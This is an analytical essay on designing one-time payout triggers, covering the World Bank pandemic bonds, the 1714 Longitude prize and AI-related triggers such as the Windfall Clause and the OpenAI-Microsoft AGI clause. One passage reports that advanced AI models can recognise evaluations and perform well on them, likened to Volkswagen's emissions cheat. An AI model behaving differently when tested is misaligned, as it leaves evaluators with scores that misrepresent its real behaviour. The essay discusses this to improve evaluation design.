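Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist at Harvard, was one of the main critics of the bonds. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes her argument in *Nature* that the Bank had made the bonds attractive to investors by making a payout less likely. She wanted the money spent on detecting and treating disease instead. In *Pandemic bonds*, Jonas (2019) cites World Bank analyses that found annual returns of 25% to 88% on poor countries' investments in human and veterinary health systems. Lawrence Summers, once the Bank's chief economist, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake", according to *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 review of pandemic financing.

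The Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, Mukesh Chawla, replied that the bonds filled a gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid (Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out*). The Bank later argued that its Covid-19 payout had been early for the recipients, since IDA countries had only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the payout conditions were met. But a follow-up post in the Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* points out that those cases came from 59 countries. The money therefore came too late to keep the virus out of those countries, though early enough to help hospitals prepare.

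The financial press made the case for investors. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* accepted some of the criticism but argued that the bonds were insurance, and that insurance pays only when strict conditions are met. Before the payout, GlobalCapital agreed with critics that the bonds were badly designed but defended the wider market for catastrophe bonds.

Jonas was right that strict conditions made a payout less likely, but they also made the cover cheaper. If the trigger had been twice as likely to fire, the same premiums would have bought roughly half as much cover, or about $212 million instead of $425 million. Donors could reasonably have preferred either more cover or a likelier payout. Donors paid $107.2 million and the insurance paid out $195.8 million, so investors did badly. Much of that was luck, because the trigger fired three months before the bonds were due to mature. If the pandemic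 had begun a year later, they would have got all their money back.

### Measure, threshold or purpose

In the case of Ebola, the main fault was confusion about what the bonds were for. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) quotes Kim promising in 2017 that "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to stop the disease. The bonds' prospectus did not offer this. Madhav and colleagues argue that the facility was designed for epidemics in several countries, so the debate should have been about that choice and not just about the trigger. Not paying for an epidemic in one country was correct under the contract but fell short of what Kim had promised.

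Even if the bonds had required only four deaths in a second country, the spread condition would not have been met until June 2019, when the epidemic had already killed well over a thousand people. Money for containment has to arrive before the disease crosses a border, so a condition that requires deaths in a second country is the wrong measure for that purpose.

Covid-19 was the kind of event the bonds were meant to cover, but the waiting period took up about 12 of the 15 weeks between WHO's first notice and AIR's report. In 12 weeks, cases that double every four weeks grow eightfold, which may be tolerable, but cases that double every week grow about 4,000-fold. A single waiting period could not suit both, and a designer could have seen this without any record of coronavirus pandemics.

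The growth condition was also a poor measure. It added only about a week to the wait, plus more than two weeks for the data and the calculation, but outsiders could not easily check it because, according to Madhav and colleagues, its method and data were not readily accessible. They want triggers to be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance, and find that the facility fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. People are more likely to suspect that a trigger was designed not to fire if they can't work out whether it should have.

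### After the bonds

The World Bank had planned a second round of bonds, but it let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility on 30 April 2021. The nearest replacement is the Pandemic Fund, which the Bank has hosted since 2022. The Fund had raised $2 billion from 24 governments and three philanthropic donors, according to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB, 2025). It mainly gives multi-year grants to help countries prepare for outbreaks, which is closer to what Jonas had recommended. The old facility could pay only for responding to an outbreak that had already reached the country.

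The Fund can also provide emergency money, and Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that it gave support during recent Ebola and mpox outbreaks. Its main trigger is a WHO declaration of a public health emergency of international concern, after which the Fund's board considers whether to pay (Pandemic Fund (2025)). With this trigger, payment depends on the judgement of WHO and the board rather than on a formula like the one the bonds used.

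WHO made that declaration for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, 11 weeks before AIR's second report. But it declared an emergency over Ebola in the Congo only in July 2019, almost a year into the epidemic. Madhav and colleagues warn that such declarations depend partly on politics, and that WHO's committees have not applied their criteria consistently. Officials may also become more or less willing to declare an emergency once money depends on it.

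## The longitude prize of 1714

In July 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. The reward combined a formula, as in the World Bank's pandemic bonds, with officials' judgement, as in the Pandemic Fund. The method's error had to fall within a set limit, and anyone could compute that error after a test voyage. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", which somebody had to interpret. The clockmaker John Harrison met the limit easily in 1764, but the argument over the second requirement lasted until 1773.

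### Longitude as a question of time

Sailors could find their latitude from the height of the sun at noon. They had to estimate longitude, their position east or west, from the ship's speed and course, and they often got it badly wrong. In 1707 an English fleet ran onto the rocks of the Scilly Islands, and about 2,000 men died.

Harrison explains in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) how to find a ship's longitude with a clock. The earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes, so noon comes four minutes later for each degree that a ship sails west. If it is noon on the ship when a clock set at home shows three in the afternoon, the ship is 45 degrees west of home.

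The same arithmetic converts clock errors into distances. A minute of longitude is a sixtieth of a degree, so it corresponds to four seconds of time, and at the equator it covers one nautical mile. A 40-second clock error therefore puts the ship's calculated position off by 10 nautical miles there. The table applies this to the three rewards, assuming a six-week voyage to the West Indies.

| Reward | Largest error allowed | Equivalent clock error | Average per day over six weeks |
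|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 nautical miles | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | 40 nautical miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | 30 nautical miles | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

According to Shipping Wonders of the World, even the best pocket watches of the time could not be trusted to within five minutes a day. A five-minute error would put a ship's calculated position off by 75 nautical miles after one day, too much to qualify for even the lowest reward.

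### The terms of the Act

The Act's preamble, reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, describes the known methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". In the reward clause, Parliament promised the money to whoever discovered "a proper Method", without choosing among the known ones. People later proposed eclipses, the position of the moon, magnetic readings, signals and clocks.

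The Act named 24 judges, called Commissioners. Half the reward was due when most of them agreed that a method worked within 80 miles of the shore. The other half was due when a ship used the method to sail from Great Britain to the West Indies within the permitted error. XNATMAP's *The Longitude Reward* adds that the Commissioners could pay what they thought fit for a method that fell short but still seemed useful.

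The limit on the error did not need to be validated against earlier inventions because geometry linked it to the goal, so it would work even for a device that nobody in 1714 had imagined. The phrase "practicable and useful" was less definite. Oxford University Press (2020) takes it to mean a method that a sailor, as opposed to an academic, could use. A good watch easily meets that standard, but one watch is not enough if the phrase means that ordinary ships must be able to obtain the method.

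### Jamaica, 1761 to 1762

Harrison built three large sea clocks before he made his fourth timekeeper, a watch now called H4. His son William left Portsmouth with it in November 1761 and reached Jamaica in January. By the usual account, the watch was 5.1 seconds slow after 81 days, an error of about one nautical mile. According to an article in Ocean Navigator, this figure depends on two numbers that nobody had settled before the voyage.

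One issue was H4's rate, the amount the watch gained or lost each day. A navigator can correct for a steady gain or loss. At Portsmouth, H4 had lost 24 seconds in nine days, or 2.66 seconds a day, which comes to about 216 seconds over 81 days. Without this correction, the watch was about 221 seconds slow at Jamaica, an error of some 52 nautical miles, which would have been good enough for £10,000 but not for £20,000.

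The Harrisons had not declared a rate to the officials. A supporter, almost certainly the telescope maker James Short, published it a year later. Captain Cook Society's *Solving the Problem of Longitude* calls the allowance predetermined, and the measurements behind it do seem to have come before the voyage, but the judges had no figure to hold the Harrisons to. With a rate of *r* seconds a day, the remaining error is

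221 − 81*r* seconds.

At Jamaica's latitude, 30 nautical miles corresponds to about 126 seconds, so any rate between roughly 1.2 and 4.3 seconds a day would have won the top reward. Harrison's rate is near the middle of this range and came from real measurements, so this calculation is no reason to suspect him of choosing it to win. But if the judges had accepted a rate specified after the voyage, a dishonest inventor could easily have chosen one that won.

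The other unsettled number was the longitude of Jamaica. Charts and manuals from the early 1760s misplaced Port Royal by 32 to 60 seconds of time, up to half the error allowed for the top reward. Short used a better figure, based on a transit of Mercury, but it still put the difference in longitude from Portsmouth off by nine seconds. With that error corrected, the watch was 14.1 seconds slow instead of 5.1.

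The Commissioners, by now known as the Board of Longitude, appointed three people to do the computations. Harrison complains that the Board would not let him name someone to check the results, and that he did not see them for three years. By his account, two of the three results proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

The Captain Cook Society writes that the Board dismissed the result as a fluke. The Board's minutes, held by the Cambridge Digital Library, record a more defensible reason, that the experiments so far had not been sufficient. Jonathan Betts, a curator at the National Maritime Museum, says in *Ocean Navigator* that the trial was "next to useless" without an established rate. The Board gave Harrison £2,500 and ordered another voyage.

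### Barbados, 1764

The second trial dealt with both problems. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne went ahead to Barbados to find its longitude from the moons of Jupiter. His results were within 8.77 miles of the modern position, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*. Harrison had worked out a scale of corrections for temperature.

William sailed with the watch in March 1764. The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts its error on arrival at 38.4 seconds in seven weeks, or 9.6 miles. Other accounts give 34.4 or 39.2 seconds, but all three are less than a third of the limit. Even if all of Maskelyne's error had counted against the watch, the total would have been under 20 miles.

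Before this voyage, Harrison asked the Board to add to its instructions a promise that he would receive the reward if the trial succeeded. He reports that Lord Sandwich, who was then presiding, told William that the promise would be "mere tautology" because the instructions already implied it.

### Why the Board withheld the money

Everyone agreed that H4 had kept time within the limit for the £20,000 prize. According to the historian Jim Bennett (Oxford University Press, 2017), the Board still wanted to know whether Harrison could explain to other makers why the watch worked, and whether moderately competent makers could produce such watches in reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. The alternative was that H4 had succeeded through luck or one man's exceptional talent.

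These doubts call for different tests. One successful voyage does little to rule out luck, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Sending H4 on more voyages would address that doubt, but it would not show that anyone else could make the watch. To learn that, the Board needed another maker to produce a copy.

The Board seems to have cared more about whether others could copy the watch. Viscount Barrington, a Commissioner, had to defend the Board's refusal before a sceptical House of Commons in 1765. Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers* reports him as saying that the Board did not doubt the trial's success, but needed to understand how the watch worked and whether others could reproduce it.

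### The conditions of 1765

Parliament agreed to new terms, under which Harrison would receive half the reward after explaining the watch and handing over all four timekeepers. This meant another £7,500, because the Board counted the £2,500 it had already advanced. He would receive the other £10,000 once further timekeepers had been made and had passed a trial. The new terms explicitly required repetition, which the 1714 Act had not mentioned.

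Harrison explained the watch under oath in August 1765 and received the £7,500 in October. The second half was much harder to earn, because the new Act did not say how many more watches he had to make or how the Board would test them. By Harrison's account, the Board took seven months to settle the number and another eleven to propose a trial of ten months at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich and two on a ship anchored off the Kent coast. The Board still gave no assurance that a successful trial would satisfy it.

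Harrison objected that all this could prove only that a man who had made one watch could make another. He was right that his own copies would be weak evidence about other makers. The Board had also hired another maker, Larcum Kendall, to copy H4, and Harrison complained that Kendall would be paid whether or not the copy worked. Captain Cook carried a copy of H4 on his second voyage, which showed that another maker could reproduce it. Harrison thought a good watch might sell for about £100 within a few years, and perhaps for £70 or £80 with a simpler mechanism, but he admitted that any such estimate was only an opinion.

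The rate caused trouble again when Maskelyne, now Astronomer Royal, tested H4 at Greenwich in 1766 and 1767. He concluded that the watch could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree on a six-week voyage. In one six-week period it gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or almost three degrees of longitude. Harrison replied that he had altered the watch's rate after Barbados, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate first and corrected for it.

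The principle was sound, but Harrison's calculation used a rate of 16.9 seconds a day taken from those same six weeks. A rate calculated that way reduces the final error to zero however badly the watch ran in between. Harrison also made the stronger claim that this rate kept the watch within the limit over any other six weeks, except during frost or when the watch was in unusual positions, but he did not print the calculations.

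Harrison had finished a fifth timekeeper by 1770, but the Board was still not satisfied. He appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament granted him what Cambridge Digital Library's *Acts of Parliament and awards* describes as the second half of his reward. A new Act in 1774 rewrote the criteria and halved the top reward to £10,000.

### Two readings of the dispute

Dava Sobel's 1995 bestseller *Longitude* helped spread the popular story that Harrison, a self-taught craftsman, solved the problem and a board of astronomers cheated him. Maskelyne had spent years on a rival method, which finds the time at home from the moon's distance to the sun or a star. Harrison accused him of having a financial interest in it. He also complained that Maskelyne had sole control of the clock used to judge his watch, H4, and that a crooked nail could open the locks on its box.

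Harrison's best argument was that Parliament would have had no reason to specify a trial in the Act if the Commissioners had always been free to add conditions. He maintained that he first heard of this freedom after the watch had passed its trial.

Bennett and other historians are more sympathetic to the Board. In a passage quoted in The Map Room's *Harrison Reassessed*, Bennett doubts that anyone can claim, without important qualification, that Harrison solved the problem "in a practical sense". The Board had also supported Harrison for more than two decades before the quarrel, and Barrington's papers include a note that Commissioners could not win the prize themselves. The Board's interest in disclosure was not new either, since Parliament had offered Harrison £5,000 in 1763, before the Barbados trial, to reveal how the watch worked.

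Bennett (2014), in *James Short and John Harrison*, gives a further reason for wanting copies of Harrison's watch in addition to an explanation of it. Short made excellent telescope mirrors, and several astronomers tried to describe the manual skills involved but found them very difficult to put into words. If watchmaking was similar, Harrison could have explained everything honestly and still left other makers unable to build a watch as good.

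Neither side left a neutral record. Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* warns that the minutes often rest on one member's notes, and from 1765 that member was frequently Maskelyne. It is uncertain who wrote the main manuscript account from Harrison's side. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the quarrel as being about testing and replicability as well as self-interest, and notes that the Board used legislation to force a resolution.

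The two readings are partly compatible. The Board's interpretation of "practicable and useful" was reasonable, but it should have told Harrison what that required before he sent the watch to Barbados. It settled the details only after it knew the result, and then let a main advocate of the rival method run the next test.

The Act's wording supported both sides. Harrison could point to the trial clause, which required a ship to make one voyage. The Board could point to "practicable and useful" and to the word "Method", since a single watch may show that a method can work without making it available to anyone else. Even without knowing that the winner would be a watch, Parliament could have prevented the conflict, for instance by requiring two more ships to repeat the voyage with equipment made by someone other than the inventor. That rule would have suited almost any method, although the extra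 expense might have discouraged an inventor with little money.

### Graded and interim rewards

The three levels of reward protected against setting the limit too strictly, since nobody in 1714 knew whether an error of 30 nautical miles was attainable. If the best method had been accurate only to 50 miles, a single limit of 30 would have left its inventor with nothing, whereas the Act offered £10,000. However, the reward changed only at the fixed limits, so reducing the error from 31 miles to 29 added £5,000, while reducing it further to 10 added nothing.

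The Act's reward levels did not help settle the dispute, because H4 had passed the strictest one. The levels were based on accuracy, but the Board and Harrison were arguing about whether others could make and afford the watch. The 1765 terms set separate payments for disclosure and replication, but Harrison had already finished the watch by then.

The interim payments probably did more for the invention than the final prize. The Commissioners' first known meeting was in June 1737, when they gave Harrison £500 for further work. History Today's *Longitude* calls his first sea clock the only proposal in 23 years that had seemed worth a meeting. They gave him another £500 in 1742. At a discount rate of 5% a year, £20,000 payable in 1765 was worth about £5,100 in 1737. If Harrison had put his chance of winning at one in ten, the prize would have been worth about £510 to him, roughly the same as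 the first grant. A craftsman also could not pay for brass and labour with a prize he might win decades later.

These payments later strengthened Harrison's case. He argued that the Commissioners could not encourage him for nearly half a century and then decide that a timekeeper was the wrong way to find longitude. According to the bookselling site AbeBooks, the scheme awarded a total of £53,000 to more than sixty people. Harrison received about £22,000 of it over 35 years, slightly more than the top reward.

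## Which requirements are kept, relaxed or reinterpreted

Parliament's limit on the error of a longitude method worked as intended in 1764, but the parties argued for nine more years over the words "practicable and useful". The other five designs also met some of the requirements on Manheim's list easily but had difficulty with others. The table compares all six designs on the requirements that caused the most trouble.

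| Case | Simplicity: can outsiders check it? | Manipulation: who could do it? | Immediacy: how long to a result? | Validity: why should it track the event? | Fairness: who agreed beforehand? | Trust: who declares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Mostly, from published accounts | The company, by reinvesting | Until the year's accounts | Only transformative AI should earn 1% of GWP | Signatories, before anyone has won | Nobody, if the accounts are clear |
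| AGI clause | No | OpenAI, by declaring early | None, in principle | It names the event itself | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI's board, later with a panel to verify |
| AI research thresholds | Hardly | The developer, which measures itself | Often months | Faster progress must come from AI | The developer alone | The developer |
| Metaculus questions | Mostly | Forecasters have almost no influence | Years | Systems that failed the tests once failed at most work | Anyone who chooses to forecast | Three people, if there is a dispute |
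| Pandemic bonds | Hardly, because of the growth formula | Governments, with little to gain | 15 weeks for Covid-19 | It fired in simulated outbreaks | The World Bank, donors and investors | The calculation agent |
| Longitude prize | The error, but not the usefulness | The inventor, by choosing a rate afterwards | Decades | Geometry links time to distance | Parliament, with public notice to inventors | The Commissioners |

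### Simplicity and resistance to manipulation

An ordinary metric should be simple so that people know how to respond to it, but a one-time trigger should be simple so that an outsider can check whether its terms have been met. When the event comes, the parties will have a great deal of money at stake and no earlier decision to guide them. The growth condition in the pandemic bonds did not meet this requirement, because hardly anyone could repeat the calculation that delayed the payout.

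A metric is simple if the parties can agree on how to apply it, and short wording doesn't guarantee that. The AGI clause rested on a single phrase from OpenAI's charter, and the companies never agreed on how to apply it. A longer contract that named the tests, the scoring rules and the deadline would have been simpler in this sense.

Manheim expects metrics with high rewards to need more protection against gaming, and a one-time event may bring the largest payment its parties ever make. The cases support him only where the party that pays or collects also decides the metric's result, as OpenAI's board did and as AI developers still do with their safety thresholds. Forecasters have almost no influence over general AI, and governments had little to gain from gaming the pandemic bonds. A simpler formula would have improved the bonds more than extra protection against gaming.

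The two requirements can also conflict. A profit threshold is easy to understand, so a company can see how to stay below it. Manheim gives a related example from aviation, where the law limits how long airline crews can be on duty. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to bring every crew close to the limit, and crews may now be more overworked than before. The Windfall Clause's brackets remove most of the temptation to stop just short of a threshold, without making the rule much harder to understand.

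### Feedback, cost and availability

A one-time event has no later attempt that feedback could improve, so most of the designs drop the requirement for immediate feedback from the main reward.

The speed of payment is a separate requirement from feedback. A windfall payment that arrives a year late can still help people who have lost their jobs, but money to contain a virus loses much of its value within weeks. The designers of the pandemic bonds could do without feedback, but they needed a waiting period shorter than 12 weeks for a fast-growing epidemic.

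Side arrangements also provide some feedback before the event. Harrison received grants long before his watch was ready, a signatory to the Windfall Clause might make small payments for years, and reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a result as soon as everyone has answered. This feedback is useful, but it doesn't show whether the main trigger will work.

The cost of measurement matters less than usual. Manheim advises designers to spend effort in proportion to a metric's importance, and an audit costing $1 million adds only 0.1% to a payment of $1 billion. Availability is harder to secure. An ordinary metric needs data that exist now, but a trigger may need data decades from now, and some of the tests Metaculus chose in 2020 are no longer available. A contract meant to last that long should name a replacement for each source, or a rule for choosing one.

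### From correlation to a causal argument

Validity changes more than any other requirement. With no past events to check the metric against, a designer has to argue that the event would move it. That argument should hold in many different futures, because nobody knows which one will happen.

The longitude limit passes this test because geometry links it to the goal, regardless of the method used. The profit threshold passes only for futures in which one company captures the gains from general AI. The Metaculus tests relied on a correlation among weaker systems that has not held for newer ones.

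The pandemic bonds fit the claim less well, because their designers had data on smaller outbreaks and could base the trigger partly on observation. It still would have helped to have a short list of imagined futures that included an epidemic shrinking in the country where it began while growing everywhere else. Working through that case would have shown that a combined growth figure could be misleading.

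The development impact bond may be the closest ordinary equivalent of these triggers. Investors fund a social programme and earn a return if it reaches agreed results. The bond's metric must also be ready in advance. Manheim summarises lessons that Sturla, Shah and McManus drew from the experience of the research organisation IDinsight. The results should reflect real improvements in people's lives, be measurable and "hold up under pressure", and an evaluator must be able to attribute them convincingly to the programme. Anthropic's acceleration test similarly requires that AI plausibly caused much of the faster progress. But an evaluator can compare pupils in a school programme with pupils outside it, and cannot compare the AI industry with one that develops without AI's help, because none exists.

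A causal argument also needs a settled goal. Manheim lists unclear or conflicting goals as one of the four main causes of bad metrics, and thinks that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none. Two of the cases had this problem. The pandemic bonds' promised and actual purposes differed, and the Windfall Clause could be meant to detect either general AI or concentrated profits. Past data would not have settled what either was for, but the designers could have settled it by discussion before they chose a number.

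### Agreement before the outcome

Manheim's questions about fairness concern a metric's effects, which nobody can observe before a one-time event. Agreeing on the terms early can partly replace those observations, because people who do not know who will win have less reason to push for terms that favour themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall, and the Longitude Act's rewards were open to every inventor and every method.

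The AGI clause contradicts the idea that early agreement is enough. OpenAI and Microsoft signed it years before AGI seemed close, but both knew from the start that OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI. They were uncertain only about when this would happen and how much it would be worth. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies are often more willing to join a windfall clause after they learn who is ahead, which is another reason to doubt that early agreement is enough.

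Early agreement also settles only the questions that the terms answer. Harrison knew the wording of the 1714 Act long before he built his watch, but it left open whether the Commissioners could add conditions. Early agreement also does not protect people who take no part in it, such as the public in the case of the AGI clause.

The older questions about fairness therefore remain useful. For example, the Windfall Clause could collect almost nothing from a large group of separate monopolies, even if all of them had signed it willingly.

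### Who declares the event

Manheim tabulates whether each of 13 strategies tends to help or harm six of his seven requirements. He leaves out the seventh, trust, although distrust caused some of the worst disputes in these cases. Harrison did not trust Maskelyne to test his watch, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

When a definition calls for judgement, the parties have to trust whoever applies it. They can also avoid the need for judgement, as OpenAI and Microsoft did by adopting a calendar date, and as investors in catastrophe bonds did by turning to measurements such as wind speed. The parties therefore need to trust the person who declares the event only until they agree on a number to use instead.

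Using a formula does not always remove the need for trust. Investors and poor countries still had to rely on AIR's growth calculation. AI adds a further difficulty, because the system being tested may affect the result. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. Advanced AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, and the essay argues that they can learn to perform well on them without being instructed to. An honest examiner could then report an accurate score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves in actual use.

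The essay recommends specifying a procedure, including who takes part in the decision and what counts as evidence, instead of a number. This would have helped the AGI panel, whose announced terms covered neither, but not the pandemic bonds, where the procedure was detailed and the formula was at fault.

### What can stand in for validation

A causal analysis is the most general substitute, and most of the others depend on it, but a causal argument can be persuasive and still be wrong. Pre-gaming is a way to look for flaws in the argument before anyone relies on it. Manheim connects pre-gaming with the "pre-mortem", an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

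For a profit trigger, participants might begin by imagining that, ten years from now, general AI runs much of the economy and the clause has paid nothing. They might explain that the developer reinvested its income, sold the technology to a company that had not signed, or lost its profits to competitors. Some of these failures do not involve cheating, so the exercise should cover markets and accidents as well as dishonesty.

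Manheim warns that organisations often run such exercises badly, and that rules against every imagined trick can end up dictating how people must work. Parliament avoided the second problem in 1714 by leaving the method open. If it had required an astronomical method to keep out unreliable clocks, it would have excluded the clock that won.

Simulation is most useful when people have observed the parts of an event but not the whole, as with pandemics. A simulation of the first general AI would be based on far fewer observations, so its output would mostly reflect the designer's assumptions about prices, competition and investment. It could still expose an error in a formula, provided the modellers included futures they considered unlikely.

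Small early obligations, like those in the Windfall Clause, test whether the payment process works, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level or whether a signatory would be willing to pay much larger sums.

Using several measures together offers some protection against a fault in any one of them. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of automated hiring, where separate measures track accuracy, equal selection rates between groups and stability across different sets of applicants. Keeping the measures separate shows when improving one worsens another. But a trigger must produce a yes or a no, so the designer also needs a rule for combining them. The pandemic bonds required every condition to be met, which made false triggers rarer and misses more common. Anthropic's research threshold can be met by either of two tests, which has the opposite effect.

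Adding measures does not help if the same thing defeats all of them. Manheim makes this point about exams, where testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in every one. Similarly, reported profits and dividends would both fall if a developer reinvested its income. Profits and market value are a better pair, because investors may value a company highly while it is still losing money.

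A panel can deal with circumstances that no list of measures anticipated, but it might also write a new definition of success after seeing the winner. Manheim suggests limiting post hoc specification to dropping or reweighting parts of a metric that the parties fixed earlier. He adds that the parties should know the process in advance and that an uninvolved third party should decide. For example, a contract could require a system to pass five named tests for general AI, and let the panel drop up to two that have leaked or that nobody runs any more, but not add any. This rule would deal with an abandoned Atari test without letting the panel redefine general AI.

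Medical regulation offers a model for planning changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI calls for companies to plan which modifications they will make later and how they will validate them. According to Issues in Science and Technology, this builds revision into the evaluation from the start. Unlike a one-time event, however, a device in use keeps producing results that can show whether a modification worked.

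Review dates are useful for a similar reason. The essay proposes a sunset clause for every major AI evaluation framework, so that a benchmark becomes invalid unless somebody revalidates it periodically. Reviewers can look for a sudden rush of perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, or test questions that have leaked into training data. These signs show that a test no longer distinguishes between systems, but a test without them may still fail to recognise general AI.

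An automatic sunset would also be dangerous for a one-time trigger. If the terms lapse for six months in every five years while the parties negotiate, and the event is equally likely at any moment, there is a 10% chance that it will happen during a gap. Keeping the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones is safer.

Having no metric is sometimes better than having a bad one. Manheim recommends this when the perverse incentives would do more harm than better motivation would do good. People can still keep the measurements for information, since an unusual reading is a good reason to investigate even if it doesn't identify the problem. Anthropic's index of automated research could be used this way even if it never triggered a duty. The drawback is that nobody is obliged to do anything when the event happens, as with the uranium windfall in the Belgian Congo.

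### Strategies that need a second round

Manheim describes side effects of nearly every strategy. The second and third columns of the table below summarise his discussion of the main strategies, and the last column shows how they apply to a one-time event.

| Strategy | Benefit | Side effect | With only one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring behaviour | Reveals cheating and gradual drift | Adds cost and delay | Useful before the event, too late after it |
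| Several measures | Makes gaming harder | Adds complexity, and each measure needs its own protection | Works if they fail for different reasons |
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a metric they do not know | Leaks over time | Leaks matter less, but nobody can price a hidden duty |
| Post hoc specification | Gaming can be detected and ignored | Delays feedback and invites unfair choices | Works within preset limits |
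| Randomisation | Makes gaming less rewarding on average | Seems unfair and adds complexity | A single draw decides everything |
| Human judgement | Notices what the numbers leave out | Takes time and encourages flattery | Works, but the judges have no record on such events |
| A fixed target instead of a maximum | Reduces the pressure to go too far | Encourages complacency, and limits become targets | Works best if payments rise gradually |
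| No metric | Creates no perverse incentives | Leaves part of the system unmanaged | There may be no chance to add one later |

Randomisation is the requirement that loses the most value when an event happens only once. It protects an annual bonus scheme because luck tends to even out over many years and many employees. Manheim also values it because designers can give different groups different metrics and compare the results. A single event has no groups to compare, and a company that loses $100 billion on one draw has no later draws to offset the loss.

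Secrecy fails for a different reason. A company will not sign a promise without knowing what would trigger it. Manheim thinks secret metrics work best when people use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam questions, so having only one round would otherwise be an advantage. The parties can at most hide the terms from everyone else, as Amazon did with the milestone in its OpenAI contract. That protects their commercial secrets but doesn't stop either of them from gaming the metric.

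Learning from failure also requires repetition. Issues in Science and Technology recommends that institutions study why a benchmark stops working and question the assumptions that made it seem adequate. The management theorist Chris Argyris called this process double-loop learning. AI benchmarks fail often enough to make it practical. A designer can therefore learn from the failures of measures used in the lead-up to general AI, but if the trigger itself fails, the lesson will come too late to use.

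### A choice between triggers

Suppose a designer has to choose between a profit trigger, an expert panel, and a rule that pays if either one fires. Three futures matter:

- In world 1, general AI arrives and brings its maker huge profits.
- In world 2, general AI arrives without huge profits.
- In world 3, a company earns huge profits without general AI.

Otherwise nothing happens. A miss counts as a loss of 10 and a false trigger as a loss of 2, in whatever unit the designer prefers. The panel never declares general AI when it doesn't exist, but fails to declare it 30% of the time when it does. These figures are illustrative.

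Take probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three worlds. The profit trigger misses in world 2 and fires falsely in world 3, so its expected loss is

(0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 2) = 2.2.

The panel can miss in world 1 or world 2, for an expected loss of

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.2) × 10 = 1.5.

If either one can fire, a miss occurs only in world 2 and only when the panel is silent. False triggers still occur in world 3, so the expected loss is

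(0.2 × 0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.8.

A second designer is more confident that general AI would be profitable, and chooses probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. The table gives both designers' expected losses, first with the original penalties and then with the penalties swapped, to 2 for a miss and 10 for a false trigger.

| Option | First probabilities | Second probabilities | First, costs swapped | Second, costs swapped |
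|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit trigger | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Panel | 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Either one | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| No trigger | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The two designers disagree about whether a profit trigger is better than a panel, but with the original weights on the two errors, both would choose a rule that either one can trigger. With the weights swapped, both would choose the panel alone. In this example, they can agree on a trigger without agreeing on the probabilities, as long as they agree on which error is worse.

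A short calculation shows why. Adding the profit trigger to the panel prevents the panel's misses in world 1 but causes false triggers in world 3. If *M* is the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false trigger, and *p*₁ and *p*₃ the probabilities of worlds 1 and 3, the addition is worthwhile when

0.3 × *p*₁ × *M* > *p*₃ × *F*.

With the original costs, this holds unless world 3 is at least 1.5 times as likely as world 1, but with the costs swapped, it holds only if world 3 is less than 0.06 times as likely as world 1. The designers' ratios, 0.33 and 0.10, are both between 0.06 and 1.5, so both designers change their choice when the costs are swapped. The probability of world 2 does not affect this comparison.

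Disagreement about the costs is harder to resolve because they fall on different people. A company that signs a windfall clause bears the cost of a false trigger, while the public bears most of the cost of a miss. The company may therefore argue for a panel and the public for letting either trigger fire, even if they hold the same beliefs about AI. In *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, Lempert (2014) suggests starting from a wide range of ethical and factual views and finding which ones change the ranking of the options. Here, that would lead a negotiator to focus less on forecasts and more on who bears the cost of each mistake.

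The designer can also change the losses that errors cause. Suppose that a false trigger causes a loss of 10 because the company cannot recover the money. If the contract held each payment in a separate account until a later review, and refunded it after a false trigger, that loss might fall to 1. With the loss from a miss still at 2, letting either trigger release the payment would again be best under both sets of probabilities. Its expected loss would be 0.22 under one set and 0.08 under the other, compared with 0.30 and 0.33 for the panel. This arrangement would pay too late for an epidemic, but it might suit a windfall.

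The last row of the table shows when having no metric makes sense. With the swapped costs and the first designer's probabilities, having no trigger is better than using the profit trigger, and slightly better than letting either trigger fire. The panel is still better than no trigger, because it never fires by mistake.

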